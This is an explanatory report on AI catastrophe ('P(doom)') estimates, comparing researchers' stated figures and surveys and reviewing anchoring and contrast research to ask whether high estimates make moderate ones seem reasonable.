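# Do High AI Catastrophe Estimates Make Moderate Ones Look Reasonable? Anchoring, Contrast and Credibility

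## What the claim says and which numbers it concerns

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Some well-known researchers put it above 90 percent, while others who also worry about AI put it at 10 percent. This report asks whether hearing "95 percent" from one person makes a listener find "10 percent" from another more reasonable.

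People on AI forums and elsewhere give two answers. One is that a 95% estimate makes a 10% estimate sound sober, so the people who say 10%, and the policies they recommend, benefit from the more extreme estimates. The other is that experts who disagree so widely evidently do not know the risk, so the 10% estimate loses credibility along with the 95% one. Both are plausible, and psychologists have documented effects that would push in each direction. No experiment seems to have fully tested either answer with AI estimates, so much of the evidence has to come from studies of other subjects.

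### Who says what

The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. It remained insider shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several prominent researchers began to warn the public about AI. It has never had one agreed meaning. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) uses it for the probability of human extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

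In what follows, a high estimate is one of about 50 to 99 percent and a moderate estimate one of about 5 to 20 percent. The labels describe size and imply nothing about who is right. At the high end:

- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, says 99.99 percent in Scribner's account and 99 percent in that of Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.
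- Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says more than 95 percent.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher, said more than 90 percent in April 2025.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years in September 2026, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The figure appears in Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a mathematician's sceptical essay.
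- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent in October 2026, on the condition that someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks.

At the moderate end:

- Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, credits that post with making the term mainstream.
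- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that his number was 10 to 20 percent. He gave the same range in October, this time for extinction over the coming decades.
- Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that an AI takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he thinks the risk is significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions.
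- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk about 20 percent.

Hinton could go on both lists. In June 2024 he said that his own estimate was above 50 percent, but that he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent to account for other people's views. He told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", and he does not defend either figure as a measurement. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his October interview with the *Guardian*, he uses the number to convey seriousness; nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of overturning.

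Whether 10 percent counts as moderate also depends on which estimates it is compared with. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below 0.01 percent in 2024. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger's figure is large compared with these.

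The public reaction in the autumn of 2026 suggests that 10 percent had not come to sound mild. Shendruk called Hubinger's statement "an otherwise wild claim" that the percentage made look scientific. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called extinction predictions irresponsible and unscientific, and that he singled out Hinton by name, not Yampolskiy. Huang has a commercial interest in AI, and nobody can say how he would have reacted if no one had ever said 99 percent. Still, his response rules out the simplest version of the claim, that 10 percent seems moderate to everyone as long as someone else says 95.

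### What surveys of researchers found

Quotations over-represent people with strong views and public platforms. The usual corrective is a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals. One version of a question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. When the question was limited to 100 years, the median was again 5 percent and the mean, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also cites, was 14.4 percent.

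A minority of high estimates can raise the mean without changing the median. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 95, the median is 5 and the mean is 14. The real answers were more spread out, but high estimates raised their mean in the same way. "AI researchers say 5 percent" (the median) and "AI researchers say 16 percent" (the mean) are both accurate reports of the same replies. If a journalist picks the mean, the high estimates raise the headline number through arithmetic, before it has any psychological effect on listeners.

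These figures are now three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 its lead author still described the results as "coming soon". There are newer polls, but with different questions and respondents. Scribner reproduces a chart from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, who asked experts how likely various kinds of AI-related catastrophic harm were between 2025 and 2030 on the current path. The answers ran from 12.8 percent for false information to 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities. Catastrophic harm can fall far short of extinction, so these figures do not update the 2023 median.

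In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on extinction-level risks, asked attendees how likely extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Most had long since concluded that such risks deserve their time, so the poll is a poor guide to expert opinion in general. But it shows that what counts as a moderate estimate depends on the group, since an answer of 10 percent was in the bottom quarter here.

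### Numbers that measure different things

Part of the disagreement between high and moderate estimates disappears on inspection, because the speakers are answering different questions.

Estimates of AI catastrophe can concern different events. In April 2023 Christiano published several probabilities at once. He gave about 50 percent to humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, about 20 percent to extinction, and about 20 percent to an AI takeover, with some overlap. His estimate could therefore look high or moderate depending on which figure a reporter quoted. Several attendees at the 2026 summit made a similar distinction; one put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

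The period matters just as much. Hubinger's 10 percent covers a decade and Christiano's covers a year. With a constant yearly risk *r*, the risk over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A 10 percent risk every year for ten years comes to about 65 percent, while 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, the figure Christiano said was too low. The conversion is crude because Hubinger said "more than" 10 percent, neither man is known to think the yearly risk is constant, and a takeover need not kill everyone. But a listener who remembers both estimates as "about 10 percent" misses a difference of up to tenfold. The period can also change when an estimate is repeated. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

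Conditions produce the largest gaps. A conditional estimate gives the probability of catastrophe supposing that something else happens first, such as somebody building superintelligence. An unconditional estimate allows for the chance that it never happens. The two are linked by

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom if built) + P(not built) × P(doom if not built).

Suppose Anna thinks superintelligence would be 95 percent likely to be fatal, but gives it only a 10 percent chance of existing by 2040 because she expects governments to stop it. If it doesn't exist by then, she puts the risk from lesser AI at 0.5 percent. Her unconditional estimate is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.005, or just under 10 percent. Ben thinks superintelligence is 80 percent likely to exist by 2040 and 12 percent likely to be fatal if it does, with a 2 percent risk if it doesn't. His unconditional estimate is 0.80 × 0.12 + 0.20 ×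 0.02, or 10 percent.

If Anna tells an audience "95 percent" and Ben says "10 percent", the audience will think they cannot both be sane. But their overall forecasts match, because Anna's 95 percent applies only if someone builds superintelligence. They disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is and whether anyone will build it, and this matters because Anna's overall forecast depends entirely on governments doing what she expects. Her 95 percent is a reason to prevent anyone from building it. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional in the same way.

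The example proves only that a near-certain conditional claim is compatible with a moderate unconditional one. Many people with high estimates do not share Anna's optimism about governments. If Williams thought regulation or a slowdown had a 50 percent chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10 percent, his estimate would fall only from 70 percent to 40, still far from Hubinger's.

It is hard to say how much the condition moves an ordinary person's answer. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares put the 2023 question to people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard, adding an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires fell in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the researchers' median. Kestin and Soares list the added instruction as one possible reason for the difference,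 along with the audience's self-selection, the multiple-choice format and more than two years of AI progress, but their design can't separate these effects.

### Three outcomes for the listener

When somebody says that high estimates "make the moderate ones look reasonable", they may be talking about any of three changes in the listener.

- The listener's own estimate: how likely they themselves think catastrophe is.
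- Perceived moderation: how reasonable or middle-of-the-road the second speaker seems to them.
- Support for a proposal, such as compulsory safety testing or a ban on superintelligence.

A listener's own estimate, opinion of a speaker and policy position can change separately. A listener who starts at 3 percent might hear both speakers, stay at 3 percent, and decide that the one who said 10 percent is sensible, though they still disagree. Another might rise to 15 percent and find the same speaker complacent. Either might support or oppose compulsory testing, since a person can find a 3 percent risk of extinction intolerable, or believe the risk is 15 percent but think testing would be useless.

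A moderate estimate also need not come with a moderate proposal. Christiano, whose estimate is 10 percent, told his interviewer that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and admitted that few people share that view. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI containment body. How reasonable 10 percent sounds therefore doesn't settle how reasonable any policy sounds.

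Kestin and Soares measured two of the three outcomes. After the Harvard event, the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, which had almost no room to rise, went from 93 to 96 percent. They did not ask how moderate anyone seemed, and the event did not contrast a speaker who gave a high estimate with one who gave a moderate estimate, so their results do not test the claim.

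### What each effect would do

People arguing about the claim mix up six effects. Anchoring is the shift of a person's estimate toward a number they saw or heard earlier, called the anchor. A contrast effect is a shift away from an extreme comparison, so that 10 percent seems small after 95. Door-in-the-face is a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes the smaller request they wanted granted all along. A radical flank effect is an increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderate group caused by what its radical group does. Source discounting means giving a claim less weight because the claim or the person making it seems implausible. Arbitrariness is the suspicion that wildly conflicting numbers are all made up.

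Below is what each would do, if it operates, to a listener who meets a high AI estimate and then a moderate one.

| Effect | Listener's own estimate | Perceived moderation of the "10 percent" speaker | Support for that speaker's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rises toward the high number | No direct change | Rises only if support follows the estimate |
| Contrast | No direct change, though the risk may feel smaller | Rises | Unclear: the proposal seems milder, but so does the danger |
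| Door-in-the-face | No change | May rise if the speaker appears to have made a concession | Rises, if the same side makes both requests and the listener refuses the first |
| Radical flank | No direct change | Rises or falls, depending on whether the listener separates the two camps | Rises or falls with it |
| Source discounting | Moves little | Unchanged, or falls if the listener lumps the speakers together | Unchanged or falls |
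| Arbitrariness | Becomes less certain, or the listener stops holding one | Falls: 10 seems as invented as 95 | Falls, or comes to rest on reasons other than the numbers |

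## Anchoring: a high number raises the listener's own estimate

If high estimates of AI catastrophe work by anchoring, a person who hears "95 percent" will estimate a higher risk than they otherwise would. Psychologists have tested such predictions for fifty years on rivers, house prices, basketball scores and, in one case, nuclear war. Applying their results to p(doom) is an extrapolation, and some results carry over better than others.

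### The standard experiment

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked the volunteers whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people whose number was 10 and 45 percent among those whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

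Most later experiments keep these two steps, a comparison with the anchor and then an estimate. A common measure of the result is the anchoring index, which is the share of the gap between two anchors that reappears in people's estimates:

Anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

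Suppose one group considers whether the chance of AI catastrophe is above or below 10 percent, and another considers whether it is above or below 95 percent. The anchors are 85 points apart, and 0.36 × 85 is about 31. If the first group's median estimate was 15 percent, the second group's would be about 46 percent.

Real listeners should move much less than that. Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers had to compare the number with the truth and then give an estimate, whereas someone reading an interview with Yudkowsky doesn't have to do either and may not form an estimate for weeks, if ever. Many listeners also already have a view, or have heard "10 percent" and "less than 0.01 percent" from other people. And the index tends to shrink when anchors are far outside what people believe, so multiplying it by 85 probably overstates the shift even in a laboratory. However, a number from a well-known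 researcher gives listeners some reason to move, unlike the 1974 number, which came from a wheel.

Whether an anchor is high or low depends on the audience. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) collected estimates from people who saw no anchor, then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers. By that standard, 10 percent is a fairly high anchor for the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, whose median estimate was 5 percent. It would be a low anchor for the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares questioned, and should pull their estimates down, because their typical answer was already near 50 percent. A figure of 95 percent is high for both groups.

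### Estimates of nuclear war

The experiment closest to p(doom) dates from the 1980s. The psychologist Scott Plous suspected that anchoring might occur only on questions people don't care about, such as the membership of the United Nations. He therefore asked about the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which people had thought about and did care about. His textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes surveys of more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987. Before giving their own estimate, some respondents said whether the chance was greater or less than 1 percent. Others answered the same question with 90 percent or, in one version, 99 percent. A third group gave an estimate without first considering any figure.

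The people who started from 1 percent gave lower estimates than the third group, and those who started from 90 or 99 percent gave higher ones. Asking about the chance of war *not* happening made no significant difference. The effect also did not seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how worried they were.

This is good evidence that a number in the nineties can raise people's estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe. It doesn't fully match the AI case, because the anchors were part of a question's wording, with no speaker for respondents to admire or dismiss, and because everyone had to compare the anchor with their own belief.

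In 1986 a guest columnist in the *New York Times* argued that a missile defence able to stop 99 percent of Soviet warheads might still be inadequate. Plous thought the columnist had undermined his own argument by giving readers a figure of 99 percent for how well such defences work. Plous did not test this on readers, but if he is right, an article that quotes "99 percent chance of doom" to mock it would anchor its readers too.

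### Why estimates move toward the anchor

Psychologists agree far more that anchoring happens than on why it happens. The cause matters here because the competing explanations imply different effects on a listener who finds an estimate of 95 percent ridiculous.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, sees that it is wrong, moves away, and stops too soon. In a later version of this explanation, the person stops at the first value that seems acceptable. Someone who finds anything between 2 and 30 percent believable would stop near 30 if they started at 95, and near 2 if they started at 1. So this listener can reject 95 percent outright and still end up with a higher estimate because of it.

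The adjustment account doesn't explain why anchors also work when they are believable to begin with, since there is then nothing to adjust away from. It also predicts that, if adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (December 2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 people and did not find the effect. They would discard the present version of the model, though they still think some model of adjustment is the most promising direction for research.

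Selective accessibility explains anchoring by the facts that the comparison brings to mind. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler give the example of someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles. That person tests the idea that it might be about that long, perhaps by picturing the whole north–south extent of the United States. If the anchor is 200 miles, they need only picture Louisiana. When they then estimate the river's length, the facts that fit the anchor come to mind most easily. In the same way, someone who seriously considers whether AI catastrophe is 95 percent likely would think of ways it could happen, and those would still be on their mind when they made their own estimate.

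To test this, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students about the size of a landmark, for instance whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (for others, 25 metres). Half then estimated the same dimension and half a different one, such as the gate's width. The high and low groups' estimates were 1.75 standard deviations apart when the dimension stayed the same and only 0.24 apart when it changed. If the number alone caused the effect, changing the dimension would not have mattered. The sample was very small, however, and a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues reports failures to replicate a key result of the theory.

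Strack and Mussweiler expected absurd anchors to work differently from plausible ones. People can tell from general knowledge about rivers that the Mississippi is shorter than 25,000 miles, so the comparison brings to mind little about the Mississippi itself, and any anchoring must come from adjustment. Similarly, a listener might dismiss a 95 percent estimate of AI catastrophe because doomsday predictions have always been wrong. This listener doesn't think about AI, so hearing the number brings to mind no reasons for a higher estimate.

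A newer explanation is extremeness aversion. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, argue that an anchor makes answers far from it feel extreme, and that people who are unsure avoid extreme answers. They ran seven studies with 5,279 people. In one, participants saw an expert's forecast of the number of hits in a baseball game. Before making their own forecast they said whether the true number would fall within a certain distance of the expert's. That distance was the last digit of the participant's own phone number, and participants knew it. Those who had considered a distance of 1 then moved an average of 2.82 hits from the expert's figure, while those who had considered 9 moved 4.03. A meaningless digit had changed how big a departure felt acceptable. (Lewis and colleagues designed this study partly to exclude scale distortion, the idea that an anchor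 changes how large other numbers feel, which is closer to a contrast effect.)

On this account, a listener whose hunch is 3 percent may say 8 after hearing 95, simply because 3 now feels like an extreme departure from the forecast they heard. It is the best tested of the three accounts in its own paper, but those tests involved small adjustments to sensible forecasts, and no participant had to decide how far to depart from a forecast they thought absurd.

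### How large the effect is across many experiments

Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results from the anchoring literature in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. On average, estimates after a high anchor were about 0.8 standard deviations above those after a low one (g = 0.825). If estimates follow a bell curve, the typical person in the high group gives a higher answer than roughly four in five people in the low group. The effect stayed large after they corrected for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

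The effect varied widely between experiments, and about 94 percent of that variation reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Anchoring was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something other than the quantity in question, or when it was incidental, meaning that people saw it but weren't asked to compare it with anything. A P(doom) estimate in the news meets only the last of these conditions, since it is neither random nor about a different quantity.

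The experiments in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. The project therefore also included a new preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the paper, reports both the meta-analysis and the experiment, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports the experiment separately. More extreme anchors had larger effects. Anchors that carried less information about the true answer had smaller effects, and people who felt they knew more about the subject shifted their estimates less.

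Two of these results imply opposite effects for AI estimates. A figure of 95 percent is more extreme than 50 and should move people further, but a listener may also regard it as less diagnostic, particularly after hearing Hinton describe such probabilities as a gut feeling. The experiment measured extremeness and diagnosticity separately, but a real estimate of 95 percent involves both, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

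The precision of the anchor made little or no difference. So whether Yampolskiy says 99 or 99.99 percent probably has little effect on how far a listener's own estimate moves, though it may affect how the listener sees him.

The result on knowledge suggests that high estimates would move the general public more than AI researchers. But that result is a correlation with how much people *felt* they knew, and Plous found no such pattern for nuclear war. One possible reason is that knowledge protects people from anchoring by letting them recall the answer, which they can't do for a catastrophe that has never happened. AI researchers know far more than the public about neural networks, but they have no past rate of AI catastrophe to recall either.

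Findings about what helps people resist anchoring are less certain than the effect itself. The meta-analysis links payment for accuracy to smaller effects, while the new experiment found little or no reduction. Mental overload increased anchoring in that experiment, but Röseler and colleagues (2024), who repeated earlier studies with 657 people, found no sign that either overload or warnings about anchoring made a difference.

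### Absurd anchors

Many listeners find 95 percent absurd, but experiments suggest that even an absurd number can shift people's estimates. In 1984 work that Plous describes, George Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether the Beatles had made more or fewer than 100,025 top-ten records. These anchors worked just as well as believable ones. Quattrone's team concluded that the effect grows as the anchor moves away from what people would otherwise have said, then levels off. A LessWrong essay, *Anchoring and Adjustment*, describes a similar result from Strack and Mussweiler, who asked when Einstein first visited the United States. Anchors of 1215 and 1992 pulled estimates as strongly as 1905 and 1939.

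Other researchers found that absurd anchors have a weaker effect. Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, gave people 22 easy sums, asked how many they had solved correctly, and analysed only the people who had got all 22 right. After anchors of 11 and 33, the mean estimates were 16.5 and 29.2. After the absurd anchors of −128 and 172, they were 19.7 and 24.1. The anchoring index, calculated from means instead of medians, falls from 0.58 to about 0.015.

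The nonsense anchors were nearly fourteen times as far apart as the believable ones, but they produced a gap only about a third as large, at more than four sums. The figure of 31 points for p(doom) is therefore too high. Once an anchor is well beyond what people believe, moving it further away shifts their estimates little or no further, and may even shift them less. Raising the anchor from 60 to 99 percent would then affect estimates less than raising it from 10 to 60.

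Whether 95 percent seems absurd also depends more on the listener than on the number. Unlike a negative count of sums, it is a possible probability, and some experts give that estimate. For someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, it may work like 558 degrees as an anchor for San Francisco's temperature, but for a member of the Harvard audience it is an ordinary high anchor.

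### A number nobody asks the listener to consider

In nearly all of these experiments, participants had to compare the anchor with the quantity they were estimating, which people reading the news don't do. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) tested whether a number can anchor people who never have to make that comparison.

In one experiment, 549 students received an "identification number" of about 1,930 and later estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. In between, some checked only the colour of the ink, some checked whether the number was greater than 100, and others checked whether it was greater than 1,920 or 1,940. A further group did the standard anchoring task of comparing the number with the number of physicians. Estimates rose with the attention the task demanded. The mean was 221 physicians without any number and 755 after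 the full comparison, while checking the ink had only a small effect. Most students thought the number had not influenced them, but even their average estimate was 322.

In another experiment, students copied out figures of around 4,500 for a supposed handwriting study, then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer within 40 years. Copying five pages of figures raised their estimates, but copying one page did not. In a third experiment, an irrelevant number swayed only those who knew little about the subject.

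These results suggest that a passing "95 percent" in a headline should have little effect on a listener's own estimate, and that a long interview about the number, or hearing it every week for a year, should have more. Even that larger effect is uncertain, because Schley and Weingarten found a weak or null average effect for incidental anchors.

But Wilson and colleagues deliberately used meaningless numbers, and p(doom) has a meaning, so a better parallel may be a study of estate agents by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, which Plous also describes. Dozens of agents toured a house in Tucson, Arizona, that an appraiser had valued at $135,000. Each received a ten-page packet, identical except for the listing price. Nobody asked them to compare that price with anything. Agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 estimated the appraised value at about $114,000 on average, and those who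 saw $149,900 estimated it at about $129,000. The index is nearly 0.5, higher than for the wheel of fortune, even though the agents were professionals with plenty of other information. Only about one in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations.

The word "anchoring" is ambiguous in this study. Owners don't choose listing prices at random, so an agent who leans toward the price may be learning from it. Likewise, a listener who raises their estimate after hearing 95 percent from somebody who has studied AI for twenty years may be taking an informed opinion into account. A high number can raise the estimate through learning or through the pull of the number itself, but learning depends more on trust. It should stop if the listener thinks the speaker knows nothing, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers moved toward a number from a wheel.

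Listeners who follow the subject will also have heard more than one estimate. Wilson and colleagues found that their anchors had no effect on the questions after the one about cancer, which led them to suspect that two competing numbers in memory dilute each other. Plous similarly recommends countering an anchor by thinking of an equally extreme number in the opposite direction. LeCun's "below 0.01 percent" could counter Yudkowsky's "more than 95" for anyone who hears both.

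### What a higher estimate does for the 10 percent speaker

If hearing "95 percent" raises a listener's estimate from 3 percent to 8, the listener may find Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" sensible, but if it raises the estimate to 30, the listener may find Hubinger's figure too low. Stronger anchoring can therefore make a moderate estimate seem less reasonable.

The experiments cannot settle which outcome is more common, because in most of them participants had no speaker to judge. They estimated percentages, prices and numbers of stairs, and the anchor usually came from a wheel, a slip of paper or the wording of a question. Even a large shift in a person's estimate may not change their decisions. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that anchors strongly changed judgments of medical risk but not the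 choice of treatment.

So even strong evidence for anchoring shows only that hearing "95 percent" can raise people's own estimates. Someone who says "10 percent" to look moderate needs the high number to change how people see the lower one or the person who gives it.

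## Contrast: a high number makes a moderate one look small

A warm day feels cool to someone stepping off a hot bus. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Anchoring changes a listener's own estimate, while contrast changes how large someone else's estimate feels. A listener who hears "95 percent" might experience both, raising their own estimate from 3 percent to 8 and feeling that Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is on the low side.

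### The same risk beside a larger one

Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad (2002), in *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, tested contrast with probabilities. They gave 188 students descriptions of invented diseases, with each one's prevalence among women and men. The figure for women was always 12 percent. For a disease that made the stomach churn, some students read that 4 percent of men had it and others read that 20 percent did. The students later rated women's vulnerability to the disease from 1 to 7. The mean rating was 4.08 among those who had read 4 percent and 3.43 among those who had read 20 percent.

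The comparison figure made no significant difference to the rate students recalled for three of the four diseases tested. Even among students who correctly remembered 12 percent for the stomach disease, those who had seen the higher figure for men gave lower ratings.

In a later experiment, 91 students learned that one disease affected 11 percent of women and 4 percent of men, and that another affected 12 percent of women and 20 percent of men. They tended to rate women as more vulnerable to the 11 percent disease than to the 12 percent one, even when the instructions told them to take their time and recall the figures. The researchers then made another 81 students memorise the figures. Those who thought carefully now got the order right, while those who gave a gut reaction still tended to get it wrong.

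Windschitl and colleagues conclude that people hold a belief about an event's probability and a partly separate feeling of how likely it is. Someone told "12 percent" can believe the probability is 12 percent, but how likely the event feels depends on what appears next to that number. If AI estimates work the same way, a reader could remember Hubinger's figure exactly and still find it less alarming because an article printed it beside Yudkowsky's.

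The parallel is imperfect because a disease can affect 20 percent of men and 12 percent of women, whereas 95 percent and 10 percent may be rival answers to one question. A listener who thinks Yudkowsky might be right has a reason to raise their own estimate, which the students did not have. A listener who thinks his number is worthless may not use it as a comparison. Windschitl and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that an irrelevant figure would produce little or no contrast.

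They also describe a 1983 study by Higgins and Lurie that is closer to the question of who seems moderate, because its participants judged a person. Participants read about the prison sentences that several judges had handed down. Judge Jones's sentences averaged five years in every version, but participants classed Jones as harsh when the other judges averaged 2.1 years and as lenient when the others averaged 7.9 years. Higgins and Lurie argued that people store such a label separately from the facts behind it, so the label can influence later judgments by itself. A listener who has labelled Hubinger "moderate" might therefore still think of him that way after forgetting both numbers.

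### How one number could have both effects

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how large other numbers on the same scale seem. This theory, called scale distortion, would explain both anchoring and contrast. Lewis and colleagues give the example of guessing a giraffe's weight. A guess of 1,000 pounds might ordinarily seem sensible, but it may seem far too high to someone who has just considered 15 pounds, so they guess lower.

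Suppose a listener thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely but worth some worry, and would normally call that 3 percent. After hearing "95 percent", the listener finds that small percentages feel smaller. Three percent no longer seems enough to express the worry, so the listener says 8, which looks like anchoring. Hubinger's 10 percent also feels milder, which is contrast. But the listener is as worried as before. If scale distortion is at work, a survey could find that people report a higher p(doom) after hearing high estimates, even though their level of concern hasn't changed.

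Frederick and Mochon found that estimating a wolf's weight shifted people's later estimates of a giraffe's weight, but only when both were on the same scale. They also found that an anchor shifted estimates of a camera's price about as much when people had first compared the number with the price of a GPS device as when they had compared it with the price of the camera. This suggests that the number mattered more than any facts about cameras.

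Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, found a serious problem with scale distortion as a general account of anchoring. In the study, 512 people in Prague generated random numbers from 1 to 1,000 on a simulated slot machine. For each of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, they said whether its size in metres was larger or smaller than the number they had generated. Only then did they estimate the thirteen sizes. Twelve other questions in metres separated each anchor from its estimate, and these should have overwritten any distortion. Yet estimates were about 234 metres higher after an anchor of 1,000 than after an anchor of 1, and the number people had dealt with immediately beforehand had little or no effect. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, also showed that an anchor in one unit can affect an estimate in another, which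 scale distortion does not allow.

So scale distortion is probably not the main cause of anchoring, though Bahník accepts that it explains some cases well, including the wolf and the giraffe. Contrast doesn't depend on scale distortion, since the students who read about invented diseases felt differently about the same 12 percent whatever the mechanism. But if anchoring and contrast have separate causes, a high estimate could produce one without the other.

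### How small 10 percent should seem

The psychologist Allen Parducci worked out a formula for how a set of comparisons affects the judgment of any one member. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, gives it as

*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

*J* is how large the item seems, from 0 to 1. *R*, the range value, is how far the item lies along the distance from the smallest item to the largest. *F*, the frequency value, depends on its rank. The weight *w* sets the balance between them, and Pollock, in *Theories of contextual judgement*, puts it at about 0.5 on the experimental evidence. He writes the two values as

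*R* = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

*F* = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of items − 1)

If a listener has heard estimates of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20 percent, *R* for the 10 percent estimate is 9.5 ÷ 19.5, or 0.49. That estimate is the third lowest of four, so *F* is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. With equal weights, *J* is 0.58, slightly above the middle. The table shows what happens when the listener also hears higher estimates.

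| Estimates the listener has heard (percent) | *R* for 10 percent | *F* for 10 percent | *J* for 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 5, 10, 20 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.5, 5, 10, 20, 95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 95, 99 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

A single estimate of 95 percent produces most of the effect, because it stretches the range almost fivefold. Further high estimates only lower the rank of 10 percent. If the formula applies, one well-known pessimist is enough to make 10 percent look small, and a dozen more would add fairly little.

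Parducci tested the formula in a 1968 experiment in which people turned over cards to win a few cents at a time and rated their satisfaction with each win from 1 to 7. One group's prizes ran from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly near the top of that range. The other's ran from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents a card, but their mean ratings were 4.5 and 3.4. The formula with equal weights had predicted 4.5 and 3.5. Parducci then calculated what would happen if half of the first group's 21-cent prizes were replaced with 30-cent ones. Average satisfaction would fall to 4.0, because every smaller prize would seem worse. In the table, the 95 percent estimate lowers the rating of the 10 percent one in the same way.

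He reports that the same principles hold for the heaviness of weights, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of faces. In all these experiments the researcher controlled the comparisons and presented them within one session. A person who follows AI news collects estimates over months, forgets some, and may never compare them side by side.

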